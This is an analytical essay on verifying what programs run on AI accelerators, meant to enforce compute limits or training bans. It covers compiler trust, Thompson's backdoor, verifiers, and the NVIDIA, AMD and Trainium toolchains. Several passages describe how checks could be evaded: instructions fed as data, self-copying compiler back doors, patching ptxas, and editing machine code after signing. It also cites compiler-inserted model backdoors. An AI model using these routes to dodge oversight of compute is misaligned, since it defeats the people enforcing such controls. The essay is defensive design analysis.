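Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it ever outputs updated weights. The same is true of any other question about what a program does, unless the answer is the same for all programs. Questions about a program's text are much easier. Software can check whether a program contains a certain instruction, but it can't always determine whether the program will ever reach it.

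To see why, suppose someone had a perfect detector for programs that output updated weights. For any program P, one could write a new program that runs P, discards its output, and then outputs updated weights. The new program reaches that last step only if P finishes, so the detector could determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can do that.

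The theorem assumes unlimited memory, which real chips don't have. In principle, an inspector could follow a program through every state until one repeated. But one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, so this is impractical.

### Refusing what the checker can't understand

The theorem rules out a checker that correctly returns yes or no for every program, but it allows one that sometimes returns "unknown" and is otherwise correct. A checkpoint that also refuses every program marked "unknown" would never approve a forbidden program, though it would refuse some legitimate ones.

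Suppose no program may use more than 10¹⁵ FLOP per run. The checker could require every loop to have a fixed limit on repetitions, then add up the operations. It would refuse a harmless program that repeats a calculation until the answer is accurate enough, even if three repetitions always suffice. The developer could add a limit of 100 repetitions and resubmit the program.

How practical this approach is depends on how many legitimate programs it refuses, and tensor programs suit it better than most software. In a JAX `scan`, for example, the arrays that pass from one repetition to the next must keep the same shape and number type. Fixed shapes also help the tool described in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025), which checks whether two kernels compute the same result. No procedure can do this for all programs, and *Faultless* (2026), a paper on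 checking decompilers, attributes this to loops and recursion. The tool avoids the problem by accepting only kernels whose tensor sizes, number of threads, memory addresses and branch outcomes are all known in advance, which lets it treat each thread as a plain list of steps.

Many kernels meet these conditions, but far from all do. Driscoll and colleagues cite a study in which 52 of 76 sample programs for NVIDIA GPUs accessed the same memory addresses whatever their input. The exceptions they name include kernels that choose experts in a mixture-of-experts model, a common design that sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. Many developers would not accept a checkpoint that refused these kernels.

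Custom kernels on Trainium have the same difficulty. AWS explains that most of the Python in an NKI kernel, including its ordinary loops and branches, runs during compilation and does not appear in the result. The result contains chip instructions, memory allocations, compiled loops and some arithmetic on single numbers, so a checker would have only a few kinds of construct to handle. But one of them is the on-chip loop with no fixed length, which repeats as long as a register holds a nonzero value, according to AWS's *nki.language.while_loop*. AWS says mixture-of-experts models are a common reason to use register-controlled loops.

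Requiring a limit on every loop would work here too, but it could badly overstate the compute. Suppose a model has 64 experts and a batch contains 128 blocks of tokens, each of which goes to one expert. Any expert might receive all 128 blocks, so a checker that limits each expert's loop separately must allow for 64 × 128 = 8,192 blocks, which is 64 times the real number.

### Programs that arrive as data

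An interpreter is a program that carries out instructions it reads as data. Python usually works this way. The interpreter's executable has the same hash whether the script it reads sorts a list or trains a model. A program on an accelerator could likewise read a list of numbers and perform the operation that each number stands for. An inspector who approved that program without seeing the list would have approved any computation the list could specify.

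A signature on an interpreter is accurate but nearly useless, because it doesn't cover the instructions the interpreter will run. The compiler's record has the same weakness. Searching it for gradient multiplications would find only general-purpose code, because the backward pass would be supplied later as input.

No clear boundary separates interpreters from ordinary programs. A mixture-of-experts model already lets data determine which weights it uses. The developers who trained models on Apple's engine did so partly by choosing the inputs and the order in which they ran the programs. Banning every program whose data affects the next operation would exclude most interpreters, but also many useful models.

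A program that takes instructions as data can evade a limit on purpose more easily than a limit on compute. If a checker can establish that a program never uses more than 10¹⁵ FLOP per run, that bound holds whatever instructions the program receives. To enforce a ban on training, however, the checkpoint would have to inspect and sign the data that selects operations as well as the program. This is feasible if the data is a list prepared in advance, but much harder if the model computes the selection during the run. Inspecting all the inputs would also mean handling the developer's training data.

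### Thompson's compiler

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, gives the classic reason to distrust a compiler even after reading its source code. His argument has three parts.

The simplest is a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can carry any amount of extra code along with it.

The C compiler is written in C, so each version compiles the next. Suppose programmers want the compiler to recognise `\v` as a vertical tab, which is character number 11. They write the number 11 into the source and compile it once. After that, the source can define `\v` as `\v`, because the existing compiler already translates it to 11. The number no longer appears in the source, but each new version of the compiler inherits it from the version that compiled it.

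Thompson then used the same process to preserve a back door. The altered compiler recognised the source of the Unix `login` command and produced a version that also accepted a password Thompson knew. It also recognised the source of the C compiler and inserted both alterations into the new copy. Once Thompson had compiled the altered compiler, he could remove the alterations from its source. Anyone who then read the source would find nothing wrong, but recompiling it with the existing compiler would reproduce the back door.

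Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" makes untrusted code safe. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, gives a real example of the danger, the 2009 virus Win32.Induc, which infected compilers for the Delphi language and, through them, every program they compiled.

The compiler's source code could contain a correct inspection routine while the executable leaves some customers' programs out of the log. A compromised compiler could also sabotage the programs it compiles. *ImpNet* (2022) demonstrates a back door that a machine-learning compiler inserts into a model without changing how the model handles ordinary inputs. The paper points out that compiled programs generally come with no proof that they perform the original computation.

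### Wheeler's reply

Wheeler's dissertation sets out a test for this attack, called diverse double-compiling. It needs the source code of the suspect compiler and a different compiler for the same language, which the tester trusts. In the common case of a compiler that compiles itself, the test has three steps:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the trusted compiler.
2. Use the result to compile the same source again.
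3. Compare the new result, bit for bit, with the suspect executable.

The output of step 1 will almost certainly differ from the suspect executable, because two compilers rarely produce the same machine code. But it is a translation of the same source, so it should behave the same way and produce the same output when it compiles that source. If the suspect executable contains a hidden alteration that copies itself, the files won't match, unless the trusted compiler contains the same alteration.

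The second compiler needs to be trusted only for this test. It may be slow, and may even contain malicious code, provided that none of that code affects the test. It can also be kept secret, which makes it much harder for an attacker to prepare for. It must handle every language feature that the source uses. The suspect compiler must be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, and the tester must trust the computer that runs the test and the tool that compares the files. A match then shows that the executable corresponds to the source, but someone still has to read the source.

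Wheeler tried the test on four compilers. It exposed a deliberate Trojan horse in a Lisp compiler and eventually cleared GCC, a large and widely used C compiler. GCC failed at first because its build process, contrary to its manual, reused a library from an earlier stage instead of rebuilding everything. This took a long time to find. After Wheeler corrected the build, the files matched exactly. A mismatch in a treaty inspection might have a similarly innocent cause, and the two sides would have to find it while suspecting each other.

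### A compiler from another country's company

Suppose a rival of the United States joins a treaty that relies on Google's compiler to log large training runs. The rival would worry that the compiler left American runs out of the log or damaged the rival's own programs. Governments have long had such fears. Wheeler notes that in 2003 China announced a plan to make its ministries buy locally produced software, partly because of concern about foreign "spyholes". A year later, US government auditors criticised the Department of Defense for neglecting the risks of foreign suppliers of weapons software.

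A vendor that keeps its source closed doesn't need Thompson's trick. Outsiders can't read the source of the TPU back end, so Google could put hidden behaviour there directly. Nobody outside Google can run diverse double-compiling without that source. For proprietary software, Wheeler suggests that an organisation both sides trust could receive the source, run the test and publish the hashes of executables that pass, without making the code public.

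A second compiler would be easier to find than one might expect, because the TPU compiler doesn't compile itself. XLA is written mostly in C++, and an ordinary C++ compiler produces the file that customers install, so the suspicious state needs another C++ compiler rather than another TPU compiler. The state would use its own C++ compiler to build Google's C++ compiler from source, use the result to build libtpu, and compare that build with the file Google distributes. For the comparison to work, Google would have to disclose its exact build settings, and the build would have to be deterministic.

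The source review is probably the harder part, because malicious code can look like a mistake. In 2003, an unknown attacker tried to put a back door into Linux with two lines that used `=` where a reader would expect `==`, and the developers caught it. A compiler that failed to count the FLOP in one unusual kind of loop would be just as easy to pass off as a mistake. Google already uses AI agents to look for faults in the TPU compiler's source. An inspector could presumably do the same, but the agents may miss a fault designed to evade them.

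The inspectors would also have to repeat the work for every release. Otherwise, an attacker could add a self-copying alteration to the source of one version and delete it from the next, and inspectors who read only the later source would miss it. Even a perfect review of the compiler would not cover the hardware, which comes from the same company. Thompson remarks that such alterations are harder to detect at lower levels, and that one in microcode (the instructions built into a processor) would be almost impossible to find.

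### Checking each translation

Another approach is to check the compiler's output rather than trust the compiler. In translation validation, a separate program checks whether the input and output of a single compilation mean the same thing. *ForTress* (2026) credits George Necula with introducing this for an optimising compiler in 2000. The alternative is to prove that the compiler is always correct, as Leroy did for the C compiler CompCert, but a compiler that changes every few weeks would constantly need new proofs.

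At a checkpoint, an inspector could apply the rule to the readable HLO graph and use translation validation to confirm that the executable does what the graph describes. A back door in the compiler that changed the computation would then appear as a mismatch, whoever wrote the compiler.

Researchers have built parts of such a validator for Trainium. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes Scalify, which compares the XLA graph of a model on one device with the graph of the same model split across many. Scalify applies rules that preserve a program's meaning. One rule is that several cores that each multiply part of a matrix and add their results together get the same answer as one core doing the whole multiplication. If the outputs of the two graphs are equal under these rules, the graphs are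 equivalent.

Scalify verified Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, in 2 minutes and 37 seconds on a six-core processor, and found five previously unknown bugs in AWS's software. Scalify can fail to verify a correct graph, but if its rules are sound, it won't approve a wrong one. Zulkifli and colleagues tested it only on inference graphs. An earlier tool, TrainVerify, checks distributed training but can take days on a model this size. Scalify also gets some of its information about how the model is split from an instrumented copy of the compiler, and a suspicious state would have to confirm that information another way.

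*Axon* (2026), a system for optimising tensor programs, works at a lower level, using a logic solver to check sequences of NKI instructions against the tensor operations they replace. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) lists opaque kernels among the obstacles to comparing two versions of a model. To cover the whole path, a validator would also have to read the binary executable, which requires an exact definition of every instruction. The Lean tools that AWS scientists are developing for Trainium could supply those definitions.

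Compilers often change the order of additions, which slightly changes the result because of rounding, so Driscoll and colleagues treat all values as exact real numbers. A validator that did the same would ignore small numerical differences. That is fine for counting FLOP, but it could miss some sabotage, since *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) shows that an attacker can use such differences to change a model's behaviour.

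### Making the developer supply the proof

In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula proposes that a program's producer should also prove that it is safe. The recipient publishes a formal safety policy, such as a rule about which memory addresses a program may read. The producer compiles the program however they like and attaches a proof that it obeys the policy. The recipient's computer works out from the machine code what the proof must show, then checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the computer runs the program without further checks.

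Necula's example is a hand-written function that adds up the numbers in a list. The programmer states that at every repetition of the loop, one register contains a valid list and another contains an integer. The proof shows that this is true at the start, stays true after each repetition, and makes every memory access safe. If someone tampers with the code or the proof, either the check fails or the altered program is still safe.

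This leaves the developer to find a proof, which can be very hard, while checking one is routine. In the mixture-of-experts example, the developer could prove that the 64 loops handle 128 blocks in total, and the checker would no longer have to assume 8,192. Rice's theorem still limits the checkpoint, which would refuse a harmless program if its developer couldn't find a proof.

The policy itself has to be precise enough for a proof. A limit of 10¹⁵ FLOP per run is precise enough, but a ban on training isn't until someone defines training in terms of instructions and memory. Developers could then look for a training method that falls outside the definition.

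### Native Client

Google put a simpler kind of verifier into practice. *Native Client* (Yee, Sehr and colleagues, 2009) describes a system that let a web browser run machine code from any website. The website's compiler couldn't be trusted, so the browser checked every program before running it and rejected any that broke a short list of rules.

Machine code for x86, the usual processor type in personal computers, is hard to read because its instructions vary in length. The same bytes can mean different things depending on where the processor starts reading. A malicious program could jump into the middle of a harmless instruction and so execute a forbidden one.

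Native Client prevented this by requiring a special layout. No instruction could cross a 32-byte boundary, and the program couldn't change its own code after loading. Before any jump to an address computed at run time, the program had to round that address down to a multiple of 32, which is always the start of an instruction. The verifier could then read the code from beginning to end and find every instruction the program could reach. It rejected forbidden instructions, such as direct calls to the operating system, and confirmed that every jump to a fixed address landed on a real instruction. A feature of the processor confined the program to its own area of memory.

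The verifier had fewer than 600 statements of C code and checked about 30 megabytes per second. A 300-megabyte accelerator executable would take about ten seconds to check at that speed. Adapting GCC and its companion tools to produce the required layout took fewer than 1,000 lines of changes.

Google measured the overhead on 16 standard benchmarks. Programs ran less than 5% slower on average and 13% slower at worst, and two ran slightly faster. The code grew by as much as 57.5%, mostly from the padding needed to keep instructions inside their blocks. Later versions had average slowdowns below 5% on ARM processors and below 7% on 64-bit x86 processors.

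A small verifier can still contain errors. Yee and colleagues found critical defects in early versions by feeding them randomly altered programs. An early version also allowed some instruction sequences that made certain processors freeze because of faults in the processors.

Native Client's treatment of computed jumps suggests a way to handle unpredictable loops on an accelerator. It required an extra instruction that made every possible destination acceptable, instead of trying to predict where a jump would go. A verifier for Trainium could require each on-chip loop to subtract from a protected counter and stop at zero. The 64 expert loops could share one counter with a limit of 128, and the developer wouldn't need to prove anything. On a loop that performs a 16.8-million-FLOP multiplication each time, the extra instruction should add little to the running time. Nobody has measured this,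 and the chip would need a way to stop other code from resetting the counter.

Native Client enforced isolation, which is a much simpler rule than one about a program's purpose. A training program can satisfy it by staying within its own memory and making no forbidden calls. The nearest equivalent for an inference-only chip might be a rule that programs can't write to the memory that holds the weights. But a program could write new weights elsewhere, and software on the host could then load them as if they belonged to a different model.

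### Signing compiler or independent verifier

A checkpoint could therefore rely on a compiler that signs its own output, as Apple's does, or on a small verifier that accepts any output that follows the rules, whichever compiler produced it.

| | Compiler that signs | Verifier for any compiler's output |
|---|---|---|
| What everyone must trust | The whole compiler, the process that builds it and the signing key | The verifier and its description of the chip's instructions |
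| What it can check | Named operations, shapes and traffic between chips | Instructions, loop limits and memory access |
| Who can write compilers | The vendor, or others with its permission | Anyone |
| What the vendor must disclose to inspectors | The compiler's source | The instruction format |

The verifier is clearly easier to trust than the compiler. Several people can read its 600 statements closely in a few days, while libtpu is a 137-megabyte binary. Rival states could also each write their own verifier, and the chip could require approval from all of them before loading a program. This would hardly work with compilers, because two states' compilers would produce different executables from the same model, and neither state would have a reason to trust the other's executable.

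Necula says that relying on a signature from a trusted person or compiler is a weak scheme, because even trusted people make mistakes or act maliciously. A compiler's signature does have one practical advantage, because the compiler receives the readable graph. A verifier that receives only the executable could enforce a limit on FLOP per run but would struggle to distinguish a backward pass from a physics simulation.

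The vendor would object to a verifier for commercial reasons. Publishing the instruction format would help competitors write compilers for the chip, and perhaps design similar chips. It would also remove most of the obscurity that now makes the vendor's compiler mandatory in practice. Losing that obscurity wouldn't weaken the checkpoint as long as the verifier sees every program, and researchers could write their own compilers and kernels. A verifier would also suit GPUs, which already have many compilers.

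The two designs can work together. The vendor's compiler could submit the HLO graph, the executable and a proof that they match, and a small independent checker could verify the proof before signing the executable. Inspectors would get a readable record without having to trust the compiler that produced it. The existing tools for comparing graphs and instructions are a start, but they would have to be extended to cover training, custom kernels and the final binary.

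## Whether GPUs could adopt the model: toolchains and prototypes

NVIDIA has less control over what runs on its GPUs than Google and AWS have over what runs on their chips. It sells GPUs outright to many buyers and documents a portable format that any compiler can produce, and outsiders have reverse-engineered much of the underlying machine code. A GPU checkpoint would therefore have to either restrict what code the chips accept or inspect code from many sources. Researchers have built working systems that do each of these, but to enforce memory safety rather than rules about AI.

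### PTX and SASS

*Guardian* (Pavlidakis, Vasiliadis and colleagues, 2024), a paper on sharing GPUs between customers, describes the usual way to compile code for NVIDIA GPUs. NVIDIA's compiler, nvcc, first translates a kernel into PTX, an assembly language for an idealised GPU. NVIDIA documents PTX openly and supports it on all its GPUs. An assembler called ptxas then turns the PTX into SASS, the machine code of one family of chips, and stores it in a file called a CUBIN. Applications often bundle both PTX and SASS. If the bundle has no SASS for the GPU in use, the driver compiles the PTX at run time.

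Both forms describe kernels one at a time, so neither contains the graph of the whole model. Matrix multiplications are still easy to find, because recent GPUs have special instructions for them. Gai (2026), in *Learning Exact NVIDIA SASS Encoders with F2 Linear Algebra*, takes this one from NVIDIA's library for neural networks:

```
HMMA.16816.F32.BF16 R4, R68.reuse, R72, R4
```

The instruction multiplies a 16 by 16 block of `bf16` numbers by a 16 by 8 block and adds the result to a running total, which takes 2 × 16 × 16 × 8 = 4,096 FLOP. The multiplication `y = x @ w` with 8,192 rows takes about 275 billion FLOP, so the instruction would have to run 67,108,864 times. An inspector usually couldn't work out that count from the file alone, because it depends on sizes that the host supplies when it launches the kernel.

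### Many compilers, one common assembler

Most independent compilers for NVIDIA GPUs stop at PTX. Triton, a Python-like kernel language, is the default way `torch.compile` generates GPU kernels (maderix, 2026, *Do AI Agents Make ML Compilers Obsolete?*). Triton produces PTX through LLVM, an open-source compiler toolkit, as does XLA for the kernels it generates itself. Both depend on NVIDIA's software to turn the PTX into SASS. NVIDIA's newer Tile IR format has its own closed compiler, tileiras.

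NVIDIA's position is therefore closer to Google's than one might expect from the number of GPU compilers. A check in ptxas and the driver would cover a large share of new kernels, whichever language their programmers used. But it would have less information to examine than a check in XLA, and it would miss code that bypasses ptxas.

Some of that code comes from independent tools. Mesa, the open-source project behind many Linux graphics drivers, includes NAK, a compiler that directly produces machine code for NVIDIA chips. NAK was built for graphics, not for training large models. Programmers have also written SASS assemblers since at least 2015, when Scott Gray released MaxAs for NVIDIA's Maxwell chips.

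Working below PTX has a legitimate purpose, which is to make code faster. Gai cites CuAsmRL, a system that reorders the machine instructions in compiled Triton kernels for language models. It sped them up by 9% on average and by up to 26%.

A bigger gap comes from precompiled kernels. FlashInfer, a package of such kernels, supplied 97% of the CUBINs that Gai collected for one target in NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Hugging Face also distributes kernels that users can install without compiling. Most of these presumably passed through ptxas on another machine, so a new check in ptxas would not affect copies already in circulation.

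### An assembler learned from examples

NVIDIA supplies a disassembler, which turns SASS into readable text, but no public assembler to do the reverse for recent data-center GPUs. Gai, an independent researcher, built one called F2Asm, which derives the instruction encoding from NVIDIA's compiled files.

Each SASS instruction is a 128-bit word. F2Asm assumes that each bit is the exclusive-or of a constant and a fixed set of operand bits, such as bits of a register number. Suppose it has examples of the same instruction using registers 0, 4 and 8. Comparing the words for 0 and 4 shows which bits change when the "4" bit of the register number is on, and comparing 0 and 8 does the same for the "8" bit. F2Asm can then apply both changes to get the word for register 12 without having an example of it. The examples don't show the effect of the "1" bit, so F2Asm will not encode register 1.

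Gai trained F2Asm on 3,225 CUBINs for the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations, containing about 213 million instructions. In the main test, F2Asm disassembled each file, reassembled the text and compared the result with the original. All 3.4 billion bytes of machine code matched.

F2Asm had learned from these files, so the test shows that its rules are consistent and cover that corpus, but it says less about how F2Asm handles new code. F2Asm also reproduced 3,608 Rubin files that Gai had held out, although the training files had been chosen to cover every instruction in them. It did worse on two unfamiliar software libraries, encoding 81.5% of the instructions in one and 85.4% in the other, and fully supporting only 4 of the 28 files. After Gai added 1,504 informative examples, it could encode everything it had rejected.

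Keeping an instruction format secret is thus a weak barrier once a vendor distributes a disassembler and thousands of compiled files. New chips don't strengthen the barrier much, because one set of rules worked for five Blackwell targets and another for three Rubin targets. Gai obtained the first Rubin files from a preview release of NVIDIA's software.

F2Asm encodes the control bits in SASS instructions that tell the chip how long to wait for earlier results, but unlike a compiler, it doesn't choose them. Writing a fast kernel from scratch would therefore require detailed knowledge of the chip's timing. Modifying a compiled kernel is much easier, so someone could send a harmless version through ptxas and change the machine code afterwards. Only a signature or a check on the finished code would catch this.

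The same kind of work helps inspectors. In *Automated Instruction Encoding Synthesis for Modern GPU ISA Compression*, Ma and He (2026) built a machine-readable description of SASS from text that NVIDIA's disassembler uses internally. Their disassembler's output matched NVIDIA's on 3.78 million instructions from four chip generations. The description lists 975 instruction forms for Blackwell, but the compiled programs in their test used only 354, and many of the others serve graphics. A verifier for AI workloads could start by allowing the common forms and rejecting the rest.

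### AMD's open instruction sets

AMD publishes manuals for its GPU instruction sets and develops its compiler openly as part of LLVM. Anyone can remove an inspection routine from the source, build the compiler and still get good machine code. AMD's compiler therefore can't serve as a checkpoint unless the chip rejects code from modified copies. The manuals would make a machine-code verifier easier to build for AMD's GPUs than for NVIDIA's.

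Even so, parts of the AMD RX 6900 XT remain closed. Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Honeycomb*, could find no public specification of how to initialise it, so they recorded a working start-up sequence and studied the driver's source code, where they found five security bugs. The GPU also verifies signatures on its own firmware, much as the H100 does.

### A kernel name that changes the machine code

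In 2025, Triton's developers reported that a kernel using 8-bit numbers ran more than 100 trillion FLOP per second faster when its name contained "cutlass". CUTLASS is NVIDIA's library of templates for fast matrix multiplication. Two independent checks support the report, although it sounds like a measurement error.

maknee (2025), in *Maybe consider putting "cutlass" in your CUDA/Triton kernels*, compiled a kernel with and without the word in its name. The PTX was the same apart from the name, while the SASS differed. With "cutlass", ptxas mixed memory loads in among the arithmetic, used different instructions to set registers to zero and raised the number of registers from 188 to 214. dsl-learn's *CUDA black magic* provides two PTX files that differ only in their function names, so that others can reproduce the effect.

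The benefit varies widely. In maknee's benchmarks, one CUTLASS example ran 20% slower without the optimisation, llama.cpp (a popular program for running language models) sped up by a little over 1% with it, and Triton kernels on an RTX 3090 mostly didn't change speed. Some kernels ran slower with the optimisation.

A closed compiler can therefore treat similar workloads differently for years without any mention in its documentation. NVIDIA presumably did this to tune code it knew well, but the same mechanism could slow down or log particular kernels. A foreign government that relied on ptxas would have reason to worry about this.

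The kernel's name is also as weak a signal as the names in Toulme's HLO, because maknee's few lines of Python can rename any Triton kernel.

maknee also switched the optimisation off by overwriting the seven letters of "cutlass" inside ptxas. Removing a proper inspection routine would take more skill, but the user would have the same access to the file. ptxas in its present form is no more secure than libtpu on a machine where the customer has root.

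### Validating machine code on an AMD GPU

Honeycomb is the closest existing system to a load-time verifier for GPUs. Mai and colleagues designed it so that customers who distrust one another can share one GPU. They assume that an attacker controls the compiler, the operating system and the GPU driver, and can tamper with the server's main memory. They trust the GPU and its memory, the processor's protected environments and Honeycomb's code. They don't try to stop attackers from shutting the system down or from learning secrets from timing and power use.

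The validator reads each kernel's machine code and works out which memory addresses the kernel can reach. Mai and colleagues illustrate this with a kernel that fills an array. If it runs as at most 128 blocks of 256 threads and each thread writes one four-byte number, its writes extend at most 131,072 bytes from the array's starting address. The validator can't determine that address in advance, so the developer supplies a precondition that the address must leave enough room before the end of the application's private memory. Given that condition, the validator can prove that every write is safe.

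A small monitor beneath the customer's operating system then ensures that only validated kernels run, and checks the actual arguments each time the application launches one. A second monitor, between the GPU and its driver, prevents the driver from giving one application access to another's memory.

Some memory accesses are too unpredictable for the validator. If a kernel looks up a position in one array and uses it to write to another, the developer has to add a check that runs with the kernel. Jumps to computed addresses aren't allowed, so the developer must replace them with a list of explicit choices.

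The tests covered 23 applications, including one that fine-tunes GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Validating that application's 73 kernels was a one-time step that took 162 milliseconds, and training then ran at essentially its normal speed. Inference on BERT, another language model, was 2% slower. Across all the applications, running time ranged from 11% below normal to 27% above. The largest increase was in an image-processing program, mainly because the replacement driver handled large memory copies poorly.

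Language models did well because matrix multiplications access memory in regular patterns. The matrix kernels needed no added checks, though each needed about 30 preconditions, which a script could write. Sorting steps in the GPT-2 program were less regular and did need checks, but they took less than 0.02% of the running time. The researchers had more trouble getting PyTorch to use the validated kernels than writing the preconditions.

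Honeycomb remains a prototype for one consumer GPU. Mai and colleagues had not yet turned on hardware memory protection for the part of the system that holds the GPU driver, because they had trouble passing the GPU through to it.

### Adding bounds checks to PTX

Guardian, a system by Pavlidakis and colleagues, also aims to let customers share a GPU safely, but it rewrites programs instead of proving that they are already safe. It extracts the PTX from applications and NVIDIA's libraries, then adds two instructions before each ordinary load or store to force its address into the customer's own part of the GPU's memory.

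Suppose a customer has the 16 megabytes that start at address `7fa2d0000000`, and its kernel tries to write to `7fa1d0000010`, which belongs to someone else. The first added instruction keeps only the last six digits, `000010`. The second combines them with the customer's starting address, giving `7fa2d0000010`, so the write can damage only the customer's own data.

Guardian's most relevant feature for a checkpoint is that it prevents programs from bypassing kernel rewriting. A replacement library captures each application's GPU requests and forwards them to a manager, which runs as a separate process. Only the manager can use the GPU, and it launches only rewritten kernels. Guardian does not use any SASS that the application carries.

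The manager's list included 27,987 kernels from PyTorch, with about 2.9 million loads and stores to protect. Under Guardian, machine-learning programs ran 4–12% slower than normal, 9% on average. In tests with Caffe, an older framework, capturing and forwarding requests slowed programs by up to 10% on its own, and the added instructions slowed them by another 1–4%. An ordinary comparison before each access, which could report an invalid access instead of redirecting it, raised the running time by about 70%.

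Guardian treats every kernel as potentially unsafe but trusts the manager and the machine it runs on. It was tested on workstation and gaming GPUs with CUDA 11.7, which is several generations behind current software.

Other tools give ordinary programs similar protection. *CuSafe* finds several types of memory error on standard NVIDIA GPUs with an average slowdown of 13% across 44 programs, including two Llama language models. *GPUArmor* (Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues, 2026) divides this work between software and new hardware.

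### Shaders in the browser

WebGPU, the standard that lets websites use a visitor's GPU, puts a compulsory translator on a very large number of machines. A website sends its GPU programs, called shaders, as text in a language named WGSL. The browser rejects invalid programs and translates valid ones into a form the computer's graphics system accepts. If the browser can't be sure that an array access stays in range, it adds code to keep the access in range. The GPU vendor's driver then compiles the result as usual.

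The threat here is a malicious website. WGSL has no way to include PTX or machine code, and it leaves out features that are hard to check, such as recursion and function pointers. The browser can therefore enforce its rules without knowing how any GPU encodes its instructions.

People run language models through WebGPU, so a restricted language can support serious AI workloads. But WebGPU's first version gave programs no access to the matrix units that do most of the arithmetic in AI training. The resulting slowdown is much larger than the overhead of WebGPU's safety checks, which makes that overhead hard to measure. Users can also avoid WebGPU by installing an ordinary program.

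### What would carry over to rules about AI

A compute limit could reuse much of this work. Honeycomb's monitor and Guardian's manager both handle every kernel launch, so they have access to launch information that a compiler's log lacks. The number of thread blocks and the arguments determine how much arithmetic many kernels do. Suppose each block in a kernel for `y = x @ w` computes a 128 by 128 piece of the result. If the launch request specifies 2,048 blocks and an inner dimension of 4,096, the monitor could calculate that the launch requires 2,048 × 2 × 128 × 128 × 4,096, or about 275 billion, FLOP.

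The verifier would have to derive that formula from the machine code, much as Honeycomb derives addresses. For kernels with less predictable loops, a tool like Guardian's could insert a protected counter into the PTX, like the one suggested for Trainium, and its memory checks could keep the program from changing the counter. Neither Honeycomb nor Guardian currently counts FLOP.

Checking launches also adds delay. An empty kernel took about 13 microseconds to launch on the unmodified system and 25 with Honeycomb. The added delay matters for programs that launch many tiny kernels, but it is short compared with the running time of a large matrix multiplication. CUDA also lets one kernel launch another from the GPU, so a monitor on the host would need to ban these launches or account for them separately.

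Rules about a program's purpose would benefit much less. Memory safety can be checked one kernel at a time, but whether a program is training a model depends on many kernels and the data that passes between them. Honeycomb approved every kernel in a program that trains a language model, which was correct under its own rules. The backward pass is also harder to recognise in PTX and SASS than in HLO, because a gradient multiplication uses the same `HMMA` instruction as any other.

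Honeycomb's customers want its monitors in place and can use attestation to verify that they are. But a company hiding a training run would want to avoid the monitors, and if it owned the server, it could start an ordinary operating system and use the GPU without Honeycomb.

Many GPU security tools also assume a well-meaning programmer. *WarpGuard* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), which is unrelated to the NVIDIA researchers' paper of the same name, checks jumps in SASS as programs load and run. It assumes that the code contains mistakes but wasn't written to evade the checks, whereas a treaty inspector would face code that was. But when it can't analyse a jump, it lists that jump as unsupported, so a strict operator can refuse the program.

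Of the 125 program files that Santos-Grueiro classified, 86 had no jumps that attackers can redirect, so a verifier could handle many kernels without difficult analysis. The paper also explains that checking PTX isn't enough for this purpose, because ptxas determines whether a function call remains in the machine code and where its return address is stored, and PTX shows neither.

### Three routes for NVIDIA GPUs

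NVIDIA could accept only PTX and compile it in a trusted place, accept only signed machine code, or verify machine code from any source as it loads. In principle, the choice between signing and verifying is the same as for other chips, but existing GPUs and compilers make the practical drawbacks quite different.

| | Only PTX, compiled in a trusted place | Only signed machine code | Any machine code that passes a verifier |
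|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Sends PTX to the compiler and rejects ready-made SASS | Delivers a signature with each program | Delivers the code and its preconditions to the verifier |
| Firmware | No change in a cloud; a signature check on GPUs sold outright | A signature check on every program | No change in a cloud; a verifier, or a check of its signature, on GPUs sold outright |
| Chip | Possibly none, if the compiler restricts writes and jumps | Protection against running data as code | Possibly none, if the verifier restricts writes and jumps |
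| GPUs already in use | Could work in clouds | Weak protection at best | Could work in clouds |
| Third-party compilers | Keep working if they produce PTX | Need the signer's approval for their output | Keep working if the verifier can follow their output |

The entries about chips follow from a weakness in current hardware. Lindenmeier and colleagues point out that NVIDIA GPUs can't mark memory as non-executable, so a program can write bytes into ordinary memory and then run them as instructions. A developer could get a harmless-looking kernel signed, then have it read a second kernel as data and jump to it, all without invalidating the signature.

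Honeycomb avoids this problem on AMD's hardware by proving that no kernel can write to the memory that holds code and by banning computed jumps. A verifier for NVIDIA GPUs could do the same, and a trusted compiler could add equivalent checks while translating PTX. A system that checks only signatures lacks this protection unless the signer also analyses the code or NVIDIA builds the protection into future chips.

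Accepting only PTX would disrupt developers least. NVIDIA's driver already compiles PTX when it has to, and Guardian shows that a manager can ignore SASS. Triton and XLA could continue much as before. NAK and the independent assemblers would lose access, and suppliers of ready-made kernels would have to provide PTX as well.

A cloud provider could adopt the model without new chips by putting the compiler and the only connection to the GPU outside the customer's virtual machine. A company with its own servers could bypass the compiler, partly because NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel-mode driver, the part that runs inside the operating system, as Gu and colleagues note. On those servers, the GPU itself would have to check that the trusted compiler had signed the code, which would require new chips.

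NVIDIA would gain a compulsory role for ptxas, which is now only the usual choice, but it would have to run or certify a service that compiles customers' secret kernels and cannot be down for long. The record would also be less informative than Google's, since PTX arrives one kernel at a time. NVIDIA could have frameworks send the model's graph too, but it would then need a way to confirm that the graph and the PTX match.

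To accept only signed machine code, a GPU would need to check a signature before running any program. The H100's security processor, SEC2, can decrypt and verify data arriving from the host, so it might be a sensible place for the check. The H100 doesn't currently check who compiled a kernel, but NVIDIA could add this check to new chips. For older chips, a firmware update would help only if owners installed it and couldn't return to the earlier version.

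Signing would also be a nuisance during kernel tuning, because each version would need a signature before anyone could measure its speed. maderix describes Helion, a language that generates and tests hundreds of versions of a kernel to find the fastest, and NVIDIA's AI agents explored more than 500 directions while improving one attention kernel over seven days. NVIDIA could let unsigned code run on a few development GPUs and limit how many can work together.

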